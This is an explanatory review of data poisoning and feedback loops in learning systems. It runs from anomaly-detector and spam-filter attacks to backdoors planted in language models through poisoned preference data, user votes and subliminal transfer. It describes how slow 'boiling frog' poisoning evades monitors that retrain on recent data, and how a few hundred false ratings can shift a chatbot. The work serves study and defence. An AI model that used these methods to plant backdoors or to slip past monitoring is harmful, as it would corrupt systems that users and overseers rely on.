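Keeping all history makes large shifts much harder, but for a shift of 0.18 radii it raises the number of points the attacker needs only from 180 to about 200. The real attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested needed only small shifts. They used normal requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 known types of web server attack. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so an attacker would have needed between 5% and 15% of the traffic. For one attack, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attacker failed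 with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

The last column is too optimistic for large shifts, because the formula assumes that the detector goes on accepting every honest point. Once the mean has moved far enough, some honest requests fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them and no longer learns from them, so the attacker's share of what it does learn from goes up. (Here the model's own decisions have begun to select its data, which makes this a feedback loop.)

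In a longer paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, turned this weakness into a warning signal. Rejected honest requests are false alarms, and an operator can count them. Their protected detector goes back to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning if the rate of false alarms exceeds a limit α. The bound on the expected shift is then

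D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For an attacker with 10% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5% false alarms, this gives 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 if the detector never rejected an honest point. The attacker gains very little from pushing honest requests out. To measure false alarms in time, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. This requires knowing which alarms are false, which is harder for a support assistant than for a detector tested on a sample of known normal requests.

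A language model has no centre or radius, so none of these numbers carry over to the shop's assistant, but the reason for the limit probably does. The limit exists only because honest data contradict the poison. If no honest point pulled the mean back, the expected change per incoming point would stay at ν/n, and only the number of poisoned points would matter. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted behaved in much the same way.

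### The boiling frog

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested a slow attack on a more realistic detector. The detector monitored traffic volume on the links of Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes, to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. For example, if traffic on several links usually rises and falls together, PCA represents that joint movement as one direction. The detector treated the four directions of greatest variation as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic lay outside them.

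An attacker who planned to flood a route next week could add junk traffic to it this week. This made traffic on the route vary more. PCA defines "normal" by the directions in which traffic varies most, so those directions shifted towards the route. When the flood came, less of it lay outside the normal directions, and the detector was more likely to miss it. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of such floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

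These results came from poisoning a single week. In the "boiling frog" strategy, the attacker increased the junk traffic by 5% each week and had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. By then he had added more traffic in total than in the one-week attacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of going slowly.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, explain why the slow approach is hard to notice. Operators retrain such detectors regularly, for example weekly, to keep up with changing traffic. Before each retraining, they remove the anomalies the current version flagged, which should keep attacks out of the training data. But the current version has already learned from last week's poison, so it flags less of this week's. The shop's check against last month's version has the same flaw.

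Their defence, called Antidote, replaced the statistic that the attacker was exploiting. PCA finds directions with high variance, and a few extreme values can raise variance a great deal. Antidote instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. Extreme values affect medians less. In the toy model of late parcels, one parcel that was 25 days late raised the refund group's average from 9 days to 11.7, but it would have raised the median only from 9 to 9.5. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more large deviations than the bell curve in the original detector.

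Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning badly distorted the original detector's model of normal traffic but had little effect on Antidote's. With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the original detector came close to guessing at random. Antidote did almost as well as the original when nobody was poisoning the data. A simpler remedy, letting PCA use more than four directions, did not help.

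This is good evidence for one detector and the poisoning methods tested. A median reduces the influence of extreme values, but an attacker can also send many ordinary ones. If half of the shop's refund cases were false, the median would be no safer than the average. An attacker therefore needs more data to defeat robust statistics, but the defender still has to stop him from supplying most of the data.

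### Testing a message before learning from it

In 2008 the same Berkeley group attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains the filter on everyone's mail, perhaps weekly. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail.

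The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels it as spam, which makes this clean-label poisoning. The filter then gives those words higher spam scores and starts to mistake legitimate mail for spam. When such messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make it useless.

The attacker's 1% of messages accounted for a much larger share of the words, because his messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of all messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

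A second attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker had to guess some of the words in that message. With 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages, though the researchers tried only 20 targets.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a message, RONI trains two small copies of the filter, one with the message and one without, and compares how well they sort a separate set of mail. If the message lowers accuracy too much, the filter never learns from it. In their test, each copy trained on 20 messages and sorted 50 others, and they averaged the results over five random draws.

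RONI caught every message of the first attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The two groups were easy to separate because training on each attack message made the filter sort at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly on average, compared with 4.4 fewer for the most harmful ordinary spam message. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and the very small training sets must have made the effect of a single message unusually large.

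RONI failed against the second attack because the attack targeted a message that had not yet arrived, so the test mail didn't reveal the harm. RONI would miss a backdoor for the same reason, since the test set is unlikely to contain the trigger. A slow attack like the boiling frog would also be hard to catch, because RONI tests messages one at a time and each might do very little damage. RONI also drew its test mail from the same pool as the training mail, which may already contain the attacker's messages if the attacker has been sending them for months. A trusted reference set, which people check and keep out of the learning loop, would avoid this problem but not the other two.

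Testing each training example this way would also take too much computation for a language model. Training a spam filter on 20 messages takes almost no time, but the shop couldn't fine-tune its assistant twice for every conversation. It could test a month's data in batches, but it wouldn't know which conversations made a batch harmful.

As another defence, the group reset the filter's thresholds from the data each time it retrained. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it classified almost all real spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages.

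### Slow poisoning since then

These experiments are well over fifteen years old and used models small enough to analyse by hand. Later researchers found the same conflict between adapting and resisting attack elsewhere. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, studied it in neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems and keep training while in use.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the clearest recent example. It covers a monitor for language-model services, where attackers try to copy a model by sending it questions from many accounts. The monitor learned what normal use looked like from recent weeks. It caught a campaign 95% of the time when the campaign started abruptly, but only 12% of the time when the same campaign grew steadily through the weeks the monitor was learning from. The monitor had in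 effect learned that the campaign was normal, as happened with the network detector in 2008.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside those classifiers. A company therefore can't assume that an attack that fools one will, or won't, fool the other.

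Gradual drift can make a system fail before a detector raises an alarm, even when nobody designed the drift to evade detection. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a simulated one-legged robot received slowly drifting data. At moderate rates of drift, it fell over within about 30 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data to raise an alarm. The robot was unstable to begin with and often fell with almost no drift, so a sturdier system would probably fail before detection less often.

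None of these studies used poisoned data to shift a large language model over repeated rounds of retraining. Souly and colleagues came closest. They observed a backdoor fading during clean training, but didn't test an attacker who keeps adding poison between rounds. The argument that a shop's assistant could be vulnerable to a boiling frog attack therefore rests on results from simpler models and on the fact that the assistant's updates have the same structure as theirs.

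### Is the Pravda network poisoning chatbots?

The best-known claim about slow poisoning of language models concerns the Pravda network, a group of Russia-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some researchers suspect that the sites are meant mainly for the software that collects text for AI companies. Each new model trains on a more recent copy of the web, so a network that publishes constantly could get its material into the training data for every version.

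In a 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network. Other researchers have a less alarming explanation, attributing such answers to a lack of other sources on the subject. If almost nobody else has written about an obscure rumour, a chatbot that searches for information will find the sites that spread it.

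The two explanations are partly compatible. A propagandist who knows that reliable outlets ignore a subject may choose it for that reason. In terms of the running mean, there are no honest data on that subject to pull the model back. But the explanations differ on where the network's claims should turn up. If the network has shifted the models generally, its claims should also appear in answers about widely reported events. If the problem is missing sources, they should appear mostly in answers to narrow questions, and an audit that asks about specific false claims will find more of them than an ordinary user would.

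It is also hard to call this training data poisoning, because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a false article can reach the answer that way without having affected the model's weights. A link to the article in the answer suggests that the chatbot used search, though the model may also have learned the same claim in training. If the article appeared after the model's training data ended, it can only have come through search.

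Researchers could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the false claims disappear, search was supplying them, and the company can fix the problem by removing the sites from its results. If the claims remain, they are probably in the weights, but they may not have come from the Pravda network, because many other sites repeat the same stories. Comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing would help, but successive models differ in many other ways. An audit of chatbots with search switched on can show that users are seeing propaganda, but not that anyone has poisoned a model's training.

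## When does a feedback loop amplify an error, and when does the error die out?

If a chatbot repeats a propagandist's false claim and users publish its answers, the next model may be trained on many pages that contain the claim but that the propagandist never wrote. The claim may fade if enough new, accurate pages contradict it. The outcome depends mainly on how much of the next model's data comes from the previous model, and on whether each model exaggerates the errors it learns.

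### A one-line model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the shop replaces its training data every month. A share r of the new data consists of the assistant's own drafts, which staff accepted without reading them. The rest is fresh data, some of it poisoned. Let e(t) be the error of version t, for instance the gap between its refund rate and the shop's policy. A model trained only on version t's drafts would have an error of a·e(t), and one trained only on the fresh data would have an error of b. If the two effects mix in proportion, then

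e(t+1) = r·a·e(t) + (1−r)·b

The loop gain is r·a. If it is below 1, the error settles at (1−r)·b / (1−r·a). In the table, a = 1.2, b = 0.02 (2 percentage points), and the model starts with no error.

| Share of own output (r) | Loop gain | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 30 rounds | Error in the long run | If the poisoning then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Error falls 40% a round |
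| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.1 | Error falls 4% a round |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.029 | 0.227 | Grows without limit | Error grows 8% a round |

After ten rounds, the runaway loop has a smaller error than the loop that eventually settles, because it takes in less of the poisoned fresh data. So the shop could run a dangerous loop for most of a year without seeing anything unusual in its error rate.

The value of a matters as much as that of r. If each model copied its predecessor's errors exactly (a = 1), the error would settle at b for any r below 1. The loop would then make the error appear and disappear more slowly, but would not make it larger.

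The model leaves out a good deal. A real refund rate can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, and staff would probably start to reject drafts long before then, which would lower r. Real gains also vary from round to round and from one kind of error to another. The model has no random variation and no stock of old data, and it assumes that the assistant's behaviour doesn't change what customers do. Each of these omissions turns out to matter in research on real loops. (Loops through user ratings and agent memory have the same basic form, but other things set their gain.)

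### Police who find crime where they look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. It models the software as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime records, and the chance of drawing a colour represents the software's prediction.

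If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in each is random, so the police can't learn from their records that the rates are equal. The probability of each share depends only on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Even a slight difference in rates makes the result worse. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols sent to the area with the higher rate tends to 100%. Patrols there add balls slightly faster, which brings more patrols. The other area eventually gets almost no patrols, so it produces almost no records that could correct the mistake.

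Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the police are, so they provide independent data. If the reports are accurate and count as much as the crimes that officers discover, they remove most of this error, but not all of it. The second area then gets 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%, according to the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive.

The researchers also ran the urn model with figures for the two areas of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model used only discovered crimes, that area ended up with all the patrols. Adding reported crimes reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

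They correct this by discarding some of the records. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the system should drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other. The urn then converges to the true ratio. The same filter worked on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing system, in a simulated year, though its predictions remained noisy. The filter requires a record of how often the system sent police to each area. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which the researchers call one of their most crucial assumptions.

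### Recommendations that make users more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares recommenders trained once with recommenders that keep retraining. Its simulations have 100 users with fixed tastes and add ten new items at each step. In one condition, the recommender trains once after 50 steps and runs for another 50. In the other, it starts after 10 steps and retrains at each of the next 90 steps on everything users have chosen so far, including choices it influenced.

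The researchers measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under an ideal recommender with full information about everyone's tastes. When the recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When it was retrained repeatedly, the overlap kept rising without a corresponding benefit to users. Users who benefited least from the recommendations generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour. Only a recommender that picked items at random avoided the effect.

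The two conditions also differ in how long users saw recommendations, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of retraining. The measure is also open to question, because Chaney and colleagues paired each user with whoever the recommender currently rated as most similar, and these pairs change with each retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that users' true tastes are stable, and shows that small differences in how researchers define homogenisation can lead to very different conclusions. In a separate check, Chaney and colleagues paired users at random, which avoids the problem of changing pairs, and again found more overlap than under the ideal recommender.

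### Copying the data or choosing the likeliest answer

The one-line model assumes that each version exaggerates the errors of the last. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains when this happens. In one example, photographs of health workers don't show whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds are labelled "nurse". A model that labels a random two thirds of new photographs "nurse" preserves the ratio. If it always chooses the most likely label instead, it is right more often, but it labels everyone a nurse and adds only "nurse" labels to the next training set.

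In their analysis, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and all earlier data stay in the training set. If training never increases a bias by more than δ beyond its level in the data, the total increase can't exceed

δ · (m + k)/m

With r = k/(m + k), this is δ/(1 − r), which is twice δ when the model labels half of the new examples and five times δ when it labels 80%. The bias stays bounded as long as people keep labelling a fixed share of the examples. The one-line model allows unbounded growth because each pass multiplies the error, whereas here each pass adds at most a fixed amount.

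The experiments showed how much δ matters. In an image dataset where half the pictures were dogs, the share that the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when 80% of the data was model-labelled, and by 0.3 points when 50% was. Average accuracy also rose because the dataset was growing, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the rising bias.

A second dataset contained photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, that share reached 97% when 80% of the data was model-labelled, and 95% when half was. In activities where most people were men, the bias grew towards men.

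For text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared two ways of generating sentences. Sampling picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities (here leaving out the least likely words), while beam search looks for the most probable sentence. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, more than the bound had predicted. Training the model to memorise its data kept the final beam search average to 0.8, but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

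The effect of poison also depends on whether the assistant samples its responses or always picks the likeliest one. Suppose the shop's assistant can't tell one late-parcel case from another and always drafts the likelier response. With the 250 false refusals from the earlier example, refunds are still the majority, so every draft is a refund. The loop removes the effect of the attack, but the shop overpays. With 401 false refusals, refusals become the majority and every draft is a refusal. An assistant that sampled its responses would change only gradually in both cases.

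### Model collapse

A loop can also degrade a model when nobody has added any bias or poison. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe "model collapse", in which models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare kinds of data and may eventually produce text or images with little resemblance to the original data.

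Chance alone can make rare cases disappear from a model's training data. Suppose one customer in 1,000 writes about a parcel delivered to a neighbour who has died, and each version of the assistant trains on 1,000 conversations generated by the version before. Even if every version reproduced all frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) that the first generated set would contain no such conversation, and no later version could recover the case. Models that are too simple for their data, or training that doesn't find the best fit, can add other errors.

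Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned the language model OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. They then had the model generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on it, and repeated the process through the ninth generation. The first model's perplexity on real text was 34, and it rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without any original data. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church builders with a list of jackrabbits in different colours. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

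The text came from beam search, the least stable method in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, so beam search may explain part of the decline. It can't explain all such results, because Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) used sampling in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and also saw models deteriorate when each generation's data replaced the previous generation's.

Their main objection was that developers usually add new data to old rather than throwing the old away. To compare the two policies, they trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacing the data made the error rise in every configuration, while keeping the original stories along with all the generated ones left it level or lower. Equally large datasets of purely generated stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so dataset size doesn't fully explain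 the benefit. Keeping all the data worked less well for an image generator, whose faces slowly lost details such as glasses.

A simple statistical model, linear regression, shows why keeping the data helps. Each round adds some random noise. If new data replace old, the noise from every round carries over in full, and after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of the first round. If data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is then

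1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first-round error. After 100 rounds, replacement gives 100 times the original error and accumulation gives 1.63 times.

"Avoiding collapse" here means only that the error stays bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes, citing Kazdan and colleagues, that accumulating all the generated data still leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a second remedy, adding new real data in every round, which corresponds to lowering r in the one-line model.

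The models' small size is a bigger limitation. The largest language model in either experiment had about a hundredth as many parameters as the largest model Souly and colleagues poisoned. The regression argument doesn't depend on size, but commercial language models are not linear regressions, and their developers also filter and rewrite generated text before training on it. These experiments can't establish whether keeping old data protects commercial models equally well.

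### Predictions that change what they predict

In the loops described so far, the model affects which data people collect or how they label it, while crime rates and users' tastes stay the same. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcome itself. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

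Suppose a group of borrowers would default 60% of the time at a neutral interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.3 points to the actual risk, so the loop gain is 0.3. If a model predicts 60%, the default rate becomes 63%. After retraining, the model predicts 63% and the default rate rises to 63.9%. With further retraining, the rate settles at about 64.3%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model again. A stable loop can still be harmful. The bank's forecast is now accurate, but the bank's own interest rates cause 4.3 points of the risk.

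The paper's general condition also amounts to a loop gain below 1. It involves three quantities:

- ε is how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount.
- β is the most that the slope of the training loss can change when the data or the model change by a given amount.
- γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and so how firmly the data hold it in place.

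One round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge.

An error that doesn't die out may oscillate instead of growing steadily. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, drivers may avoid the road and leave it clear. A model retrained on that day's data then predicts a clear road, and the drivers come back. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

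Later theory relaxes the condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning methods reach a form of stability, however the data respond, if their average loss over time ends up close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But it is a random mixture of all the released versions that is stable, and none of the individual versions has to be. This approach also requires releasing a large number of models, as *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out, which might take years at one release a month.

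### What an attacker could gain from a loop

These experiments on policing, recommendations, dataset bias and model collapse show accidental errors growing or persisting, and none included an attacker. Shumailov and colleagues say that model collapse is different from data poisoning. Perdomo and colleagues come closest to studying deliberate manipulation. They simulate loan applicants who alter their details to look creditworthy, much like the shop's customers who mention a lawyer to get a refund.

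The same mathematics can still describe an attack. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if somebody plants enough false discoveries to raise the first area's recorded rate to 11.2%, all patrols in the urn model will eventually go there instead of to the second area. Without the loop, the same false records would raise the first area's share only from 47.6% to 50.5%. The effect is so large because the two areas' true rates are close. The attacker has to keep adding false records, because a burst at the start would not change which area eventually gets all the patrols unless the true rates were exactly equal.

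Keeping old data also protects less well against poison than against noise. Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker can push in the same direction every time. In the regression formula, a push in round i shifts the model by 1/i of its size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not analyse a constant push, but by their formula it would shift the model after n rounds by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

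times its size. That is 2.9 times after 10 rounds and 5.2 times after 100, compared with 10 and 100 times if new data replaced old. The shift has no upper limit, though it grows more and more slowly. The urn is a harsher example, because it never discards a ball and still sends every patrol to one area.

Poison can also spread through distillation, in which a company trains a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model would presumably learn any false claim that appears in the larger model's ordinary answers. A backdoor should be harder to pass on, because those answers contain no examples of the hidden behaviour.

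But text that looks harmless may still pass on a model's traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model with a preference for owls could pass it to another model trained only on lists of numbers the first had generated. Models trained on number lists from a deliberately misaligned model gave some harmful answers. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different base models. A company that trains each version of its assistant on the previous version's output would usually keep the same base model, so traits could pass from version to version this way.

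That experiment shows that a planted trait can survive one pass through generated data, but not whether it would grow or fade over many passes. Taori and Hashimoto's design could measure this if it included an attacker who falsifies some of the m examples that people label in each round.

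## Can users' ratings and conversations poison a model?

People who rate a public chatbot's replies usually can't write training examples themselves, because the model writes the replies. But an attacker can get the model to produce the reply he wants and then vote for it.

### From a thumbs-up to changed weights

Developers collect feedback because users notice faults that other checks miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that models revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the fault in question significantly more often.

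A user's rating doesn't affect a model's weights until the next round of training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates the models in ChatGPT by first fine-tuning a pretrained model on good example responses. The model then writes new responses to a prompt. OpenAI scores these with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include correctness, safety, and whether users like the response.

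No user has rated these new responses, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two replies people would prefer. It gives each reply a score r. The scores of replies A and B imply a probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

If raters choose A in 55% of comparisons, training moves the two scores about 0.2 apart. Reinforcement learning then favours replies with high scores, but with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The size of the penalty depends on a number β. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of A against B by

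e<sup>(r(A) − r(B))/β</sup>

Suppose A flatters the customer, B doesn't, and the earlier model wrote each half of the time. With β = 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), raters' slight preference for A moves the odds of A from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the new model flatters in 88% of cases. An attacker could create that preference by adding 111 false votes for A to 1,000 evenly split ones. Actual training may stop well short of the ideal solution, but this is one way a model can exaggerate the errors it learns.

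Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses votes on individual replies, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. With any of these methods, every user usually gets the new weights, including people who never rated anything.

### What did Tay learn from its users?

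Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a promise on Tay's website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

Microsoft apologised for Tay's tweets in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). A spokesperson had already blamed a coordinated effort by some users to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

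According to the MITRE ATLAS case study, Tay used its conversations as training data, and the attackers exploited this feedback loop. They filled its dataset with offensive language by using a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat whatever they wrote. Tay then began to use such language unprompted with innocent users.

But a chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning from it. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that examined the incident within days, found that users of the message board 4chan had tried to provoke Tay for hours with little success before someone discovered the repeat command. Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. The blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed the repeated text and reused it, but withdrew this claim after finding no evidence for it. The blogger also guessed, without access to the code, that the command was a hand-written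 rule left over from development.

Tay gave at least one offensive reply when no one had used the command. That reply could have come from something Tay learned that day, as MITRE's account implies, or from the text Microsoft had trained it on before launch. Comparing Tay's answers to the same harmless questions before and after the attack could show which, but only Microsoft could have had the records. The attack is good evidence that users will organise to corrupt a chatbot, but weaker evidence that their messages changed Tay's model.

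The same blog quotes a developer whose own chatbot became racist a day or two after he activated it. He used his logs to trace the problem to one abusive user. He left the bot running, and after several months of other conversations its racism had greatly decreased but not disappeared. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles an error that fades as new data dilute it.

### Annotators who lie

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as an annotator, comparing replies for the developer. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a trigger, then marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The researchers simulated this by altering a public preference dataset from Anthropic and using it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

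The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the safer reply higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. When the researchers poisoned 212 training pairs (0.5% of the total), its accuracy fell to 42.5% on requests with the trigger but did not fall on requests without it.

The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt because the attacker no longer labels anything during reinforcement learning. The chatbot has to write some harmful replies on its own before the reward model can reinforce them. The backdoor appeared only when the researchers poisoned about 5% of the pairs (more than 2,000), though 3% was enough if the attack covered a single topic or the developer trained on the data twice.

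Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both training stages used the same prompts, which made the attack easier.

Later experiments found that attacks on DPO need less poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs made every attack succeed. Poisoning the reward model's data failed even at 5%, which seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr.

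One possible explanation is that Rando and Tramèr also left their poisoned examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, although they say the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the reward model's data worked once they had also poisoned 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. With DPO, poisoning about 22 of these examples cut the share of preference pairs they needed to poison from 2% to 1% or less.

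When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the fine-tuning data, clean preference training reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. But a small amount of poison in the preference data could bring the backdoor back, so it was still there in some form. A company that tests its model after clean preference training might wrongly conclude that the training removed the backdoor. If it then collects new ratings from the public, an attacker may be able to restore the backdoor with fewer false ratings than the company expects.

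An attack can fail even when a large share of the preference data is poisoned. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10% of the DPO pairs favoured replies with a negative stance towards AI. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all of these pairs, but the attack succeeded in only 30% of tests on one model and 7% on the other. DPO trains on the difference between two replies, so a model can learn to rank the attacker's reply higher without becoming likely to write it.

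Ordinary users may also be in a weaker position than annotators, because their votes add comparisons but can't reverse existing ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work by Nika and colleagues (2025) suggesting that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them. An attacker who can flip existing labels doesn't have this problem, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

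### A user with only prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis* by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), the attacker can only write prompts and vote on responses, as an ordinary user can. He writes a prompt that makes the model give either a true or a false statement, roughly at random, and upvotes the false one. He needs the model to produce the false statement sometimes so that he can upvote it, but his vote would teach the model very little if it always did so. GPT-5 gave the attacker's statement 43% of the time, and two smaller models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

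The researchers then simulated a round of retraining by using KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. Somebody who voted once a minute could cast 200 votes in under three and a half hours.

One of the false claims concerned an invented animal. After training, the model chose the false claim in 51% of two-option questions, up from 5%. The rate was 65% if the attacker's prompts included a natural question about the animal. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result suggests that the model had lost confidence in the correct answer rather than adopted the false one. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either case.

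The model was much harder to mislead on open-ended questions. It kept giving its original answers about the animal and the financial news even when the researchers used 5,000 examples and poisoned up to 40% of them. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

By contrast, after the standard 200 votes, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the insecure version, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. By the same reasoning, false ratings could more easily make the shop's assistant too generous with refunds than make it treat a fictional product as real.

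The researchers also repeated the animal experiment with DPO. They report an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it looks much weaker.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. For the fake news, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the success rate was still 73% when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 clean ones. Here too, little of the clean data would have contradicted the attacker.

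| Study | Poisoned data | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Comparisons for the reward model | 5% | Trigger unlocks harmful replies |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Comparisons for the reward model | 5% | Attack fails |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO pairs | 2% | Attack succeeds every time |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO pairs and refusal examples | Up to 1% and 0.5% | Attack succeeds nearly every time |
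| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO pairs | 10% | Attack succeeds in 7% or 30% of tests |
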